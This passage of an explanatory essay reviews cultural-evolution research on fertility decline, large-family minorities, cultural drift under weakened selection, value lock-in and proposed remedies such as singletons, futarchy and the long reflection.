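Selection then raises the share again, because people with the large-family norm have more children.

Suppose both biases are 10% and people with the large-family norm have 5% more children. The norm settles at about 86% of the population if parents do 80% of the teaching, but at about 30% if they do only 20%, even though selection favours it throughout. If people with the norm instead had twice as many children as everyone else, about 92% of the population would hold it even when parents did only 20% of the teaching. Teaching can overcome selection only if the difference in fertility isn't too large compared with the bias.

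Another difficulty is that the change is slow. In the same example, with a 5% difference in fertility, if parents' share of teaching suddenly drops from 80% to 20%, the large-family norm falls from 86% to only 80% after one generation and 63% after five. Patterson (2020), in *A Cultural Evolutionary Approach to Modernity*, points out that fertility usually falls to about two children per woman within 30 to 40 years, and doubts that such a weak bias could work so fast.

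Patterson suggests that other causes also lead people to have fewer children. Children can help on a farm from an early age, but cost more and contribute less in a city. Women with fewer children have more time for paid work, and as status comes to depend on careers, large families become less attractive. A couple could consciously weigh reasons like these, but people also copy those with prestige and follow what most others do.

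Schools may speed up the imitation. Denton, Kendal and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control*, modelled how acceptance of contraception could spread even though it reduces the number of children people have. In their model, education makes people more likely to pick up ideas from one another, perhaps because they meet new ideas at school or can read about them. This effect depends on the average level of education in the population, not on a person's own education.

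When few people accept contraception, and children are equally likely to follow either parent, their equations imply that its share is multiplied each generation by about:

(1 − f/2) × [1 + h(1 + γp)(1 − ψ)]

Here f is the reduction in family size when both parents accept contraception, and the reduction is f/2 when only one does. The variable h measures how easily the idea passes between people, and p is now the share of people with a high level of education. The effect of education is γ, and the strength of conformity, which holds back rare ideas, is ψ.

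Suppose f is 0.4, h is 0.3, γ is 1 and ψ is 0.4. If nobody has much education, the multiplier is 0.8 × 1.18, or 0.94, and acceptance of contraception dies out. If everyone does, the multiplier is 0.8 × 1.36, or 1.09, and acceptance spreads. People who accept contraception have the same fertility disadvantage in both cases. Once more than half of the population accepts it, conformity helps it spread.

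In an earlier model by Ihara and Feldman, which Denton and colleagues summarise, people with few children have more time to become teachers or reach other influential positions. If children learn a lot from people in these positions, small families can become the norm even when people with few children are only slightly overrepresented there.

These models show that low-fertility values can spread in this way, but not that they did. Across countries, girls' years of schooling predict fertility better than income does. However, education usually comes with better health care and lower child mortality, which also give people reasons to have fewer children. The decline in fertility probably had several causes, and the models are most useful for explaining why it could continue despite selection.

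### Can large-family minorities take over?

If schools and friends can draw children away from their parents' values, then to grow, a group has to keep its children as well as have many of them.

Suppose 1% of a population belongs to a minority that has four children per couple, or 2.0 per person. Everyone else has 1.6 per couple, or 0.8 per person. Children who leave the minority join the majority and have families of the majority's size, and nobody joins the minority. The table shows the minority's share of the population if it keeps 90%, 60% or 40% of its children.

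| Generation | 90% stay | 60% stay | 40% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 2.2% | 0.97% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 4.5% | 0.94% |
| 6 | 51.0% | 8.7% | 0.92% |

If 90% of the minority's children stay in the group, the minority overtakes the majority in six generations, or roughly 150 to 180 years. If only 40% stay, each member leaves 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8 successors within the group, the same as everyone else, and the minority's share hardly changes. Its members have two and a half times as many children as other people, but most of those children join the majority.

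Even the minority that keeps 90% of its children levels off at about 83% of the population, because the children who leave keep joining the other group. The minority that keeps 60% levels off at about 33%.

Real groups differ as widely as the ones in the table. Among the Amish, another Anabaptist group with large families, estimates of the share of children who join the church as adults are usually about 85% or higher. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 64% of Americans raised as Mormons still identified as Mormon, but only 34% of those raised as Jehovah's Witnesses still identified as Jehovah's Witnesses. Jehovah's Witnesses make up for some of these losses by recruiting, which the example leaves out. These figures measure membership rather than values, and people who leave a religion may keep much of its moral outlook.

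The example also assumes that nothing changes for six generations, and the Hutterites' shrinking families make this doubtful. Retention may change too, since a group that makes up half of a country can't keep as separate from other people as one that makes up 1%. Its members would have to run the hospitals, courts and universities, and might come to value different things while keeping the group's name. The example is therefore more useful for showing what a takeover would require than for predicting one.

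It requires both fertility and persuasion. Doubling the share of children who stay in a group adds as many members to its next generation as doubling the number of children it has, but it raises the group's share of the population more because fewer children leave to join the majority. In the example, a minority that kept 80% of its children instead of 40% would level off at about 67% of the population, while one that still kept 40% but had twice as many children would level off at 25%. At the other extreme, Bostrom mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters choose to have no children. Its values can last only as long as it keeps persuading other people's children.

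Schools are therefore one of the main places where values now compete. The Amish usually end formal schooling after the eighth grade, at about age 14. In 1972 the US Supreme Court upheld their right to do so, after Amish parents argued that high school would expose their children to values that conflicted with their way of life. Welfare can keep nearly all of a group's children alive, but schooling and everything else they learn from outsiders affect how many of them stay in the group.

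## When selection weakens, do values improve or decay?

When hunger, disease and war stop destroying societies, a society can keep customs that would once have ruined it. It might use that freedom to treat outsiders better, but it might also keep harmful norms for centuries because nothing removes them. Scholars have defended both predictions, often while describing the same changes.

### Why safety might widen moral concern

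In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell start with the example of the water flea. Some species grow spines and a helmet, but only if the young fleas detect chemicals that predators leave in the water. Armour uses energy and slows a flea down, so fleas do best if they grow it only where they need it. Biologists call a trait that adjusts to conditions like this "adaptively plastic".

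Buchanan and Powell think hostility towards outsiders is a similar trait. Distrust of strangers protected our ancestors from raids and new diseases, but it also kept them from finding trading partners, allies and people to marry. Groups that were wary in dangerous times and open in safer ones would have done better than groups that were always wary. On their account, people who grow up among signs of threat from outsiders tend to develop an "exclusivist" morality, which keeps most moral concern for their own group, while a more "inclusivist" morality can develop where such signs are rare. The trait is a matter of degree, since people can be generous to outsiders in some ways and harsh in others.

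Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to become widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions in which humans evolved. If they are right, medicine, plenty and peace should improve values in at least one respect.

They cite several pieces of evidence for this. Across cultures, xenophobic and authoritarian attitudes are more common where infectious disease is more common. Hunter-gatherers often marry into other groups and form alliances with them, which would be hard if their hostility to outsiders were fixed. In the "ultimatum game", one player proposes how to divide some money with a stranger, and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly than people from societies without them.

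None of this shows that people have an evolved mechanism that adjusts their values to their circumstances. Places with more disease are often poorer too, and people who trade every day may simply learn a rule about fair offers. But Buchanan and Powell's main conclusion requires only that people are flexible, and there is good evidence that they are, whether or not evolution favoured the flexibility itself.

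Safety also doesn't guarantee inclusive values. A merchant may treat foreigners politely because they buy his cloth, without caring what happens to them. Favouritism towards one's own group seems to vary less with circumstances than hostility to others does. Norms can outlast the conditions that produced them. Many settlers of the American South came from herding regions with little law, where a man who let an insult pass might lose his animals. Their descendants kept a culture of honour long after police and courts had made it unnecessary.

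Progress can also reverse. Buchanan and Powell argue that inclusive values will erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have. A false rumour that refugees carry a deadly disease could therefore erode these values as much as a real epidemic would, and some leaders have an interest in spreading such rumours.

Critics object to the theory for opposite reasons. Sauer, in *Butchering Benevolence*, thinks it still concedes too much to the view that our inherited psychology limits moral progress. Fabiano (2020), in *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?*, thinks it may be too confident, because even successes such as the abolition of slavery took a long time and met extreme resistance, including war. People may be flexible enough to improve, but too slow to deal with urgent problems such as the spread of nuclear weapons.

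### Do safer societies become more tolerant?

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart (2017) reached a similar view from opinion surveys conducted between 1970 and 2014 in over 100 countries, which contain more than 90% of the world's population. In *Evolutionary Modernization Theory*, he argues that people who grow up unsure of survival tend towards xenophobia, authoritarian politics and strict obedience to their group's customs, while those who grow up secure tend to be more tolerant, egalitarian and open to new ideas.

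Because the theory concerns the conditions people grow up in, it predicts a delay between a society becoming more secure and its values changing. A woman who lived through a famine as a child may still distrust outsiders at 70, even if her grandchildren don't. Inglehart (2018), in *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, adds that security weakens "pro-fertility norms", which tie women to traditional roles, and makes people more accepting of gender equality and homosexuality. On this view, smaller families are therefore part of the improvement.

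*Emancipating Sexuality* uses national surveys from 1981 to 2008 to examine the rise of "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience. It compares 81 to 93 societies with one another, follows societies over time, compares people born in different periods, and looks at individuals within their societies. A further round of surveys from 2011 to 2014 confirmed that these values were still rising.

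Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018), in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, examined whether security came first by comparing when values and income changed. No one ran such surveys in 1910, so they used the answers of people born in each decade to estimate how values had changed over the century. This works only if generations keep their differences as they age, and they found no evidence against this in about 90% of countries.

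Religion became less important before incomes rose. An increase of one standard deviation in secular values was associated with about $1,000 more income per person after 10 years and $5,000 more after 30 years. Earlier income did not predict later secularisation. Tolerance of divorce, abortion and similar things predicted growth even better, and once the researchers accounted for it, secular values added almost no predictive power.

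This is a serious problem for the idea that getting richer makes people less religious. It is less of a problem for Inglehart, because income and security don't always rise together. A country might vaccinate its children and set up pensions before its economy grows quickly, while another might grow rich from oil and stay violent. The main models also tested whether income came before secularisation, but not whether it came before tolerance. Given the surveys, secure societies are probably more tolerant, but it is less clear how much of their tolerance is caused by security.

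### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson thinks that weaker selection is dangerous. *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car on a winding road. A driver can stay on the road if the car is slow, the view is clear and the tyres grip. If enough of these get worse, the car will crash. In the same way, norms stay adaptive only if there are many cultures, selection is strong, and neither the environment nor the norms change too fast. Hanson told the podcast host Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, that all four conditions have deteriorated in the last three centuries:

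| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities, with about 1,000 people each | Perhaps 100 to 200 national cultures, and a single culture among elites |
| What removes maladaptive norms | War, famine and pandemics | Mainly differences in fertility |
| Time for the world's population or economy to double | About 1,000 years | Less than 20 years |
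| Attitude to changing norms | People try to keep their customs | Activists and youth movements try to change them |

These figures are rough, but the direction of most is hard to dispute. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, meaning change in shared norms that selection no longer keeps adaptive.

The argument applies only to norms that people can't easily change on their own. A company can try new software, and others will copy it if it works, so technology and business practices still improve quickly. But only Iran allows people to sell a kidney, so other countries have just one example to learn from, whether the policy is good or bad.

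Hanson uses two analogies to support the claim that competition between cultures matters. More of today's species descend from ancestors in broken-up habitats, such as coral reefs and rivers, where there are many small species. Industries with many small firms also innovate more than industries with a few large ones. The analogies are suggestive, but cultures have looser boundaries than species. Ivan points out that a company's finance department may learn more from other companies' finance departments than from its own engineers.

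Falling fertility is Hanson's chief evidence, since a healthy species doesn't normally shrink when it has plenty of food and few enemies. *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* lists nine ways in which once-adaptive habits may now be maladaptive. For example, pensions now support people in old age, as their children once did, and crowded cities may make people feel that the population is already too large. Weak selection would explain why these mistakes have persisted.

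In June 2026 Hanson tried to estimate this by asking five AI language models how much faster cultures would correct such mistakes if selection on group norms were as strong as it used to be. The median answer was about 5.5 times, so a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275. This is a guess, because nobody has recorded how quickly past cultures corrected their mistakes. Hanson also worded the question in a way that assumed they used to be better at it.

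Fertility is also awkward evidence for drift, because it has fallen almost everywhere. If norms drifted at random, families should have grown in some countries and shrunk in others. Hanson recognises this puzzle and allows that some drift is predictable, because people return to dispositions that culture had held in check. They might become lazier and more focused on the present, or return to forager values, with more travel and democracy and less war, religion and self-control. But shared causes such as contraception and schooling could explain the decline without any drift, and weak selection mainly explains why the decline has lasted.

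Inglehart would welcome much of this list. He and Hanson both expect safe, rich people to become freer, less warlike and less religious, and to have fewer children, but Hanson worries that such a society can't last.

If present trends continue, Hanson expects population and the economy to peak and decline, and innovation to slow to a halt. Countries that copied liberal norms because liberal societies were successful would then lose their reason to keep them. Meanwhile, groups like the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) would keep doubling every 20 years. The 400,000 Amish would number about 410 million after 200 years and 13 billion after 300, if their children stay in the community. Once in charge, these groups might grow rich, merge into a single culture and start to drift themselves.

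The claim that fewer people would mean little innovation is probably the weakest step. Hanson relies on models by the economist Charles Jones, but *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay that followed the interview, notes that Jones says they are not a forecast. The cultural evolution scholars Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson think universities and laboratories have made innovation depend less on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics, but accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going.

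### Why the number of cultures matters

A formula from population genetics shows why losing cultures could matter even if those that remain are just as sensible as before. Suppose there are N cultures and one of them adopts a new norm. The norm changes its fitness by s, so s = −0.02 means that it leaves 2% fewer successors than the others in each generation of cultures. The chance that the new norm eventually takes over everywhere is approximately:

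(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

The table gives the chance of a takeover for three kinds of norm. If a norm makes no difference to fitness, the chance is 1/N.

| Cultures | Maladaptive (s = −0.02) | Neutral (s = 0) | Adaptive (s = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 10% | 11.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 5% | 7.1% |
| 200 | 0.0014% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0% | 0.1% | 3.9% |

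With 1,000 cultures, selection almost always removes the maladaptive norm. With 20, the norm is about two-thirds as likely to take over as a neutral one. With only one, there is no selection between cultures, and any norm that culture adopts has already taken over. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997), in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, give the rule that ordinary selection needs a population larger than 1/s, where s is the difference in fitness. For a difference of 2%, that means more than 50 cultures.

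Small risks add up when a society has many norms. Suppose there are 100 norms, each with an adaptive version and one that is 2% less fit, and that cultures are equally likely to try switching in either direction. In the long run, a world of 20 cultures would have the worse version of about 32 norms at any time. A world of 10 would have about 41, and a world of 1,000 would have practically none.

Weaker selection has the same effect as fewer cultures, because the result depends mainly on the number of cultures, N, multiplied by the norm's disadvantage, s. If peace and wealth cut the disadvantage from 2% to 0.04%, 1,000 cultures would be about as bad at removing the norm as 20 cultures were before. Hanson claims that both N and s have fallen, which would make the problem much worse than either change alone.

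The model makes strong assumptions:

- The number of cultures stays the same, and each has one version of the norm.
- All cultures are equally influential, apart from the effect of the norm, and any of them can replace any other. If most countries copy one superpower, the real number is smaller than it looks.
- The norm's effect on fitness is small and constant, however many cultures have adopted it.
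- Nobody sees that the norm is harmful and decides to drop it.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because people can argue about a norm, study its effects and repeal it. The model also gives no timescale for a takeover. A generation of cultures might last for centuries, so the formula is more useful for showing why variety matters than for predicting what will happen soon.

### Could drift lead to a higher peak?

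Chance can also carry a small population across a valley to a higher peak, which selection can't do. In Sewall Wright's shifting balance theory, described earlier, the population's descendants then spread from that peak. Wright wrote in 1932 that, to evolve, "the species must not be under strict control of natural selection".

Suppose two norms each lower a culture's fitness by 2% on their own but raise it by 5% together. In a world of 20 cultures, the first norm has a 3.3% chance of taking over. If it does, adding the second norm raises fitness by about 7%, which gives the second norm about a 14% chance. The chance that both take over is therefore about 0.5%, so they could eventually do so if cultures try them many times. In a world of 1,000 cultures, the first norm would have practically no chance of taking over on its own, so both could take over only if a culture added the second norm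 before it lost the first.

Drift can also move the world back to the lower peak. If all 20 cultures had both norms, the chance of losing them by the same route would be about 0.07%. The move up would be about seven times as likely as the move down, so a small world would spend most of its time on the higher peak but would sometimes return to the lower one.

Biologists have serious doubts about Wright's theory. Coyne and colleagues accept that separate peaks exist, but find little evidence that populations become less fit on the way from one to another. They consider the final step, in which a new combination of genes spreads to the rest of the species, especially difficult because barriers between populations can stop it. In breeding experiments, selection in divided populations hasn't produced a greater response than selection in one large population. They also think the theory is too complicated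 for anyone to test whether most adaptations arose this way.

Other biologists defended Wright, and Coyne, Barton and Turelli (2000) again rejected a major role for the process. In *Teaching Evolution*, Coyne recalls that Wright's colleague James Crow gave up the theory because of the 1997 critique, though Coyne admits he is biased about the critique's influence.

Some of these objections are weaker for culture. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, but a country can copy another's entire legal code. But chance is also less necessary in culture, because reformers who understand how two norms work together can introduce both at once.

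A bigger problem for the hope that modern drift will improve values is that Wright's process needs many partly separate populations, so that one can enter a valley while the rest stay where they are. If the whole world shares one culture, everyone enters the valley together, and there is no neighbour on a higher peak to copy.

### Is there a single world culture?

Surveys of ordinary people suggest that values are not converging across countries. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 values, they calculated the average answer in every country and measured how far apart the averages were. The averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 values.

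They moved apart most on questions about individual freedom and obedience. Differences between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Australia and Pakistan show what this looks like:

| | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who consider obedience important in children | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
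| How justifiable divorce is, from 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Hanson distinguishes shallow variety, such as in food and clothing, from deep variety, such as in marriage and family size. Many of the values on which countries diverged concern marriage, sex and children, so he can't easily dismiss them as shallow. The divergence also doesn't seem to come from adding unusual countries to the survey, because it held in 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. However, it slowed, with no significant change between the last two decades.

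Hanson could answer that the monoculture exists among elites, whom a survey of the general population isn't designed to study. Jackson and Medvedev mention supporting research that found that more educated people across the world resemble Americans more closely. But if elites determined everyone's norms, Australians and Pakistanis should have become more alike.

There may still be far fewer cultures than countries. Neighbouring countries' values became more similar even as values diverged worldwide, and the link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled in strength. Hanson told Ivan that even ten cultures would be very few compared with hundreds of thousands. By the formula, selection among ten cultures would hardly filter out a norm with a 2% disadvantage. The surveys are strong evidence against a single world culture, but they began long after most of the peasant communities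 had disappeared.

They also complicate Inglehart's account. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Across the whole study, average support for values of this kind rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa.

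Inglehart could reply that many Asian countries became rich only recently, so fewer of their people grew up secure. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that growing wealth and power may instead have led some countries to reaffirm their own traditions. A few more decades of surveys could help decide between these explanations, because if Inglehart's is right, the delay should eventually end. Either way, Hong Kong's birth rate is even lower than Canada's, so low fertility doesn't depend on adopting Western views about sexual freedom.

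### Is a maladaptive change a change for the worse?

Critics of Hanson argue that selection on cultures hasn't failed. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* says that if people with low fertility dwindle and the Amish replace them, selection is working "as intended". Hanson fears the loss of things like liberality and technology, but on this view those are losses only to people who value them.

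Hanson accepted this in a reply to the post. He wrote that people who liked Roman culture should have wanted to stop Christian culture from replacing it, and that we should likewise want to protect what we value in ours. That is reasonable, but it changes the argument, which now rests on the claim that open inquiry, democracy and gender equality are worth keeping. Being adaptive matters only as a way to keep them. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* finds the reasoning suspiciously circular, because Hanson wants to save parts of our culture from natural selection but also blames our resistance to natural selection for the danger.

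The argument can avoid the circle if it separates the two kinds of value. For example, someone might be willing to give up small families to save free speech, as long as free speech can survive without them. But the argument can't treat every maladaptive norm as bad, because a norm can be good and still put its holders at a disadvantage, as in the earlier example of the hospitable villagers.

Suppose a country's hospitals treat foreigners as readily as citizens, and this leaves the country with 2% fewer successors than countries that turn foreigners away. Its norm would have practically no chance of spreading to all the others if there were 1,000 competing cultures, but a 3.3% chance if there were 20. People who think foreigners matter as much as anyone else therefore have some reason to welcome weaker selection, though a cruel norm with the same disadvantage would be just as likely to spread.

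Weaker selection gives more influence to whatever else changes values, including argument, fashion, propaganda and inherited dispositions, so it doesn't by itself make values better or worse. Buchanan and Powell give a reason to expect some of this influence to be good, since people who feel safe find it easier to care about outsiders.

Their theory also gives people who don't care about fitness a reason to worry about drift. If inclusive morality is a luxury good, it depends on a society that can keep its people safe. A country can probably keep a generous norm that slightly slows its growth. But if its norms left too few workers to run hospitals and pay pensions, people might come to see outsiders as rivals again, and the generous norm could be among the first things they gave up.

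## What could keep a civilisation from settling on poor values?

A civilisation can get stuck with poor values because every small change makes things worse, competition can drive it to an outcome nobody wanted, or its norms can drift once selection weakens. Most proposed remedies address one of these problems, and some make another worse. For example, a world government strong enough to stop ruinous competition could also forbid the experiment from which people would have learned a better way to live.

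### Making good values competitive

Bostrom wants to protect eudaemonic agents, minds that stay conscious and keep doing things for their own sake, from more efficient rivals. A society could try to stop such rivals from appearing, or it could change the rules so that eudaemonic agents do well.

Bostrom thinks the first approach can't work on its own. Even exact copies of a mind change as they grow up, learn, gain new abilities or share parts with one another. To rule out every dangerous change, a society would have to ban experiments and stay the same forever. Some people alive today would also happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread, and there is no decent way to get rid of them. He would still consider laws against the clearest dangers, such as powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

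Changing the rules is more promising, because every society already affects who succeeds. A country that enforces contracts, for instance, helps honest traders and hinders cheats. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the threat comes from minds that outsource their thinking. A ban would eliminate the benefits of outsourcing, so he suggests taxing it and subsidising eudaemonic minds. Outsourcing would continue where it was most useful, and the government could raise the tax until eudaemonic minds were thriving.

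Suppose the outsourcers and the eudaemonic minds start out equally rich, but the outsourcers' wealth grows by 5% a year and the eudaemonic minds' wealth by 3%. After 100 years, the eudaemonic minds would own 13% of the total. A yearly tax of 1% of the outsourcers' wealth, paid to the eudaemonic minds, would keep the two groups equally rich, with each group's wealth growing by 4% a year.

But suppose a neighbouring civilisation of outsourcers has no such tax and grows by 5% a year. If the two start with equal wealth, the one with the tax will own 28% of their combined wealth after 100 years and less than 1% after 500. The tax solves the problem inside the civilisation, but the same competition resumes between civilisations. Bostrom adds that a civilisation that foresaw this might scrap its policy long before its neighbour overtook it.

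He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution for long. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone shares and enforces. It could leave most of life alone and allow experiments, provided it could step in if one threatened its constitution.

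A singleton must have no outside rivals and must survive every challenge from within, including from its own settlers in distant galaxies. Bostrom suggests giving all settlers a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on to their successors. The singleton could delay widespread space settlement until it knew how to do this reliably.

The tax also requires officials who can tell which minds are eudaemonic, and selection would favour minds that are good at fooling them. Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

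### When could people choose their future?

Assadi thinks a world government is only one of three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future, the kind that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen:

- **World government.** A single government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want.
- **Strong coordination.** Separate states or groups could agree to avoid such practices and make the agreement last.
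- **Strong defensive advantage.** If defence were much easier than attack, groups could safely ignore their competitors.

People sometimes coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were in danger of overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and assigned these by lot. Each fisher then moved along one spot each day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves.

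Coordination is harder when breaking a promise could bring lasting power. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could divide the land 60–40 and avoid fighting. But the stronger country might use its new land to become even stronger and then demand the rest. To make their promises credible, countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or build machines together to enforce it.

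A programming contest in 2015 showed how someone might cheat such a machine. Entrants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear inspection. The software had to look honest to expert judges but accept fake warheads as real. The winning program could approve an object containing very little nuclear material. Assadi therefore doubts that anyone can be very confident that future technology will favour openness over deception.

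When defence is easier than attack, societies can preserve their ways of life without needing an agreement. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, the hunter-gatherers there kept a way of life that farmers had displaced from good land on the major continents. Huge distances in space might protect future societies in the same way. But those distances would also protect a cruel society, and its neighbours could do little to help its victims.

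Assadi uses the three conditions to calculate a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that no world government will form, a 60% chance that strong coordination will also be lacking if none forms, and a 50% chance that there will be no strong defensive advantage if both are lacking. The bound is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%.

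This is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are missing. It also leaves out extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI systems. If there were a 20% chance of either happening first, the minimum would fall to 12%.

The second and third probabilities must be conditional on the earlier failures. If states fail to form a world government because they distrust each other, they will probably struggle to agree on treaties too. Raising the second figure from 60% to 80% for this reason would raise the bound to 20%. Getting the bound below 1% would require setting all three figures at about 20%, which means being fairly confident that each condition would hold even if the earlier ones failed.

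The bound does not measure how bad an evolutionary future would be, and it is unclear how much anyone can do to prevent one. Assadi points out that if competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition may not achieve much.

### Keeping many societies different

A society that is stuck or drifting may need more competitors. In 2025 Aron Vallinder argued for a society that stays open to variation and competition. If many communities live differently, one of them may find a better way of living that small improvements would not have reached, and the rest can copy it. A failed experiment would leave most people elsewhere unharmed.

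Hanson has proposed ways to restore both variety and selection. In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* (2025), he lists eight, which correspond to the four conditions that he thinks have deteriorated since about 1700:

| Problem | Possible fixes |
|---|---|
| Selection is too weak | Bring back premodern poverty and disease; bring back premodern war; let capitalism run everything, including marriage, law and government; let human-level AI systems compete until wages fall to subsistence and develop their own cultures |
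| There are too few cultures | Split the world into dozens of insular cultures that still trade |
| Conditions change too fast | Slow growth so that the economy doubles every 200 years, not every 20 |
| Norms change too fast | Treat cultural activists as villains; return to the norms of cultures that were successful before 1700 |

Hanson polled people on how desirable, helpful, easy and likely each fix was. Running everything on capitalist lines and splitting up the world had the highest combined scores, and competition among AI systems had the lowest. The poll shows which fixes appealed to respondents, but it is weak evidence about which would work.

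Splitting the world into more cultures would make selection between them more effective. By the formula given earlier, a norm that leaves a culture with 2% fewer successors has about an 8% chance of taking over a world of ten cultures and a 1.3% chance in a world of 36. But this selection would filter out generous norms as well as harmful ones, and someone would have to stop people from travelling and talking to outsiders. A girl born into a harsh culture might never learn that others existed, or might be unable to leave if she did.

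Running everything by capitalism would avoid the closed borders. Companies might compete to educate children, settle disputes or govern cities, and those with bad methods would lose customers. This could cure drift, but it would select for whatever was profitable and expose more of life to the kind of competition that worries Bostrom.

Another approach is to reverse particular trends. Hanson lists 32 that might be maladaptive, including the abolition of slavery, the decline of racial and sexual discrimination, and the spread of democracy. Even if some of these do reduce fitness, most people would consider reversing them a moral disaster. Anyone who uses this approach needs some basis other than the theory of drift for deciding which maladaptive norms are worth keeping.

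Hanson would also consider handing the problem to a better form of government. He favours "futarchy", in which people choose a goal and betting markets estimate which policies would best achieve it. A community might choose a goal it could reach only if civilisation didn't collapse, and then treat that goal as sacred. But Hanson notes that futarchy is only now being tried on a small scale. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, he accepts that it might not work, because even the best experts have little idea how policy could change culture to prevent a collapse. He wants people to start practising soon by applying related systems to culture, and often uses company cultures as a simpler comparison.

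Hanson has since set aside collapse and fragmentation as terrible or infeasible, and now puts more hope in steering culture deliberately. This would require people to learn how to manage cultures, adopt more competent governments and care more about being adaptive. He thinks the last is the hardest. He warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless something other than mass death and fragmentation can drive adaptation.

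Deliberate steering could correct a harmful norm before it ruined anyone. But if one system steered the whole world, a mistake in its goal would affect everyone, and a more competent system would pursue the mistaken goal more effectively.

### Reflecting before deciding

A civilisation might avoid settling on its values too early if it spent longer thinking about them. This matters more if technology makes values easier to preserve. Assadi notes that values often change because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems that could do almost all human work wouldn't need to age or die. They could keep detailed records of a society's values, correct copying errors, and restore an earlier version of themselves if their goals drifted. People could use such systems to protect good values from competition, but a tyrant could use them equally well to protect his own.

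Value lock-in means that one set of values stays fixed for a very long time. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson distinguishes two ways this could happen. A lasting power with stable values might take over the world and impose them, or competition in a stable world might make the fittest values the most common.

Hanson doubts that immortality would be enough for a takeover or for stable values. Cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change, and software doesn't die but still deteriorates. He also expects any power that ruled Earth's civilisation to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. These are good reasons to doubt that a lock-in would be permanent, but a cruel one that lasted a million years would still be terrible for anyone who lived under it.

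MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and can work out what a good society would be before they do anything irreversible. Toby Ord has suggested it might last centuries or more, and MacAskill perhaps a million years. A million years would be only 0.1% of the time ahead if civilisation lasts another billion.

The long reflection mainly addresses the risk of getting stuck on poor values, because people could use it to look for better values that small changes would never reach. MacAskill wants people to debate freely and societies to experiment with different political systems. He also wants to prevent any single country from becoming too populous, much as competition law keeps one company from dominating a market.

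He needs limits like these because selection would continue while people were thinking. Suppose 1% of the population belongs to a group whose numbers grow by 1% more per generation than everyone else's. After 10,000 years, or about 400 generations, the group would make up 35% of the population, even if it had lost every argument. It could then win some votes because of its size.

MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger of this, because a central power able to limit competition and protect debate about values for centuries could also decide which conclusions people are allowed to reach. Competition might eventually make values converge, but Hanson guesses that central control would make them converge much faster.

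A related objection is that people could not make the world safe enough for a long reflection without first deciding some of the questions they meant to postpone. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, these include how to govern the world, whether to settle space and whether to enhance human minds. For example, people might need a world government before they could safely debate whether to have one. The entry credits the objection to Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) and Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020).

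This is a strong objection to a complete pause, but a much weaker one to delaying particular decisions. A society could postpone sending self-copying probes to other galaxies without settling every question about government. If the delay turned out to be a mistake, it would also be easier to abandon than a world state.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are, so more reflection may not help until they have corrected these flaws. AI might make reflection easier. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulations of their own reflection, from different starting points and with different methods. It would be reassuring if nearly all of them reached the same conclusion, but otherwise the person would still have to choose which version of themselves to trust.

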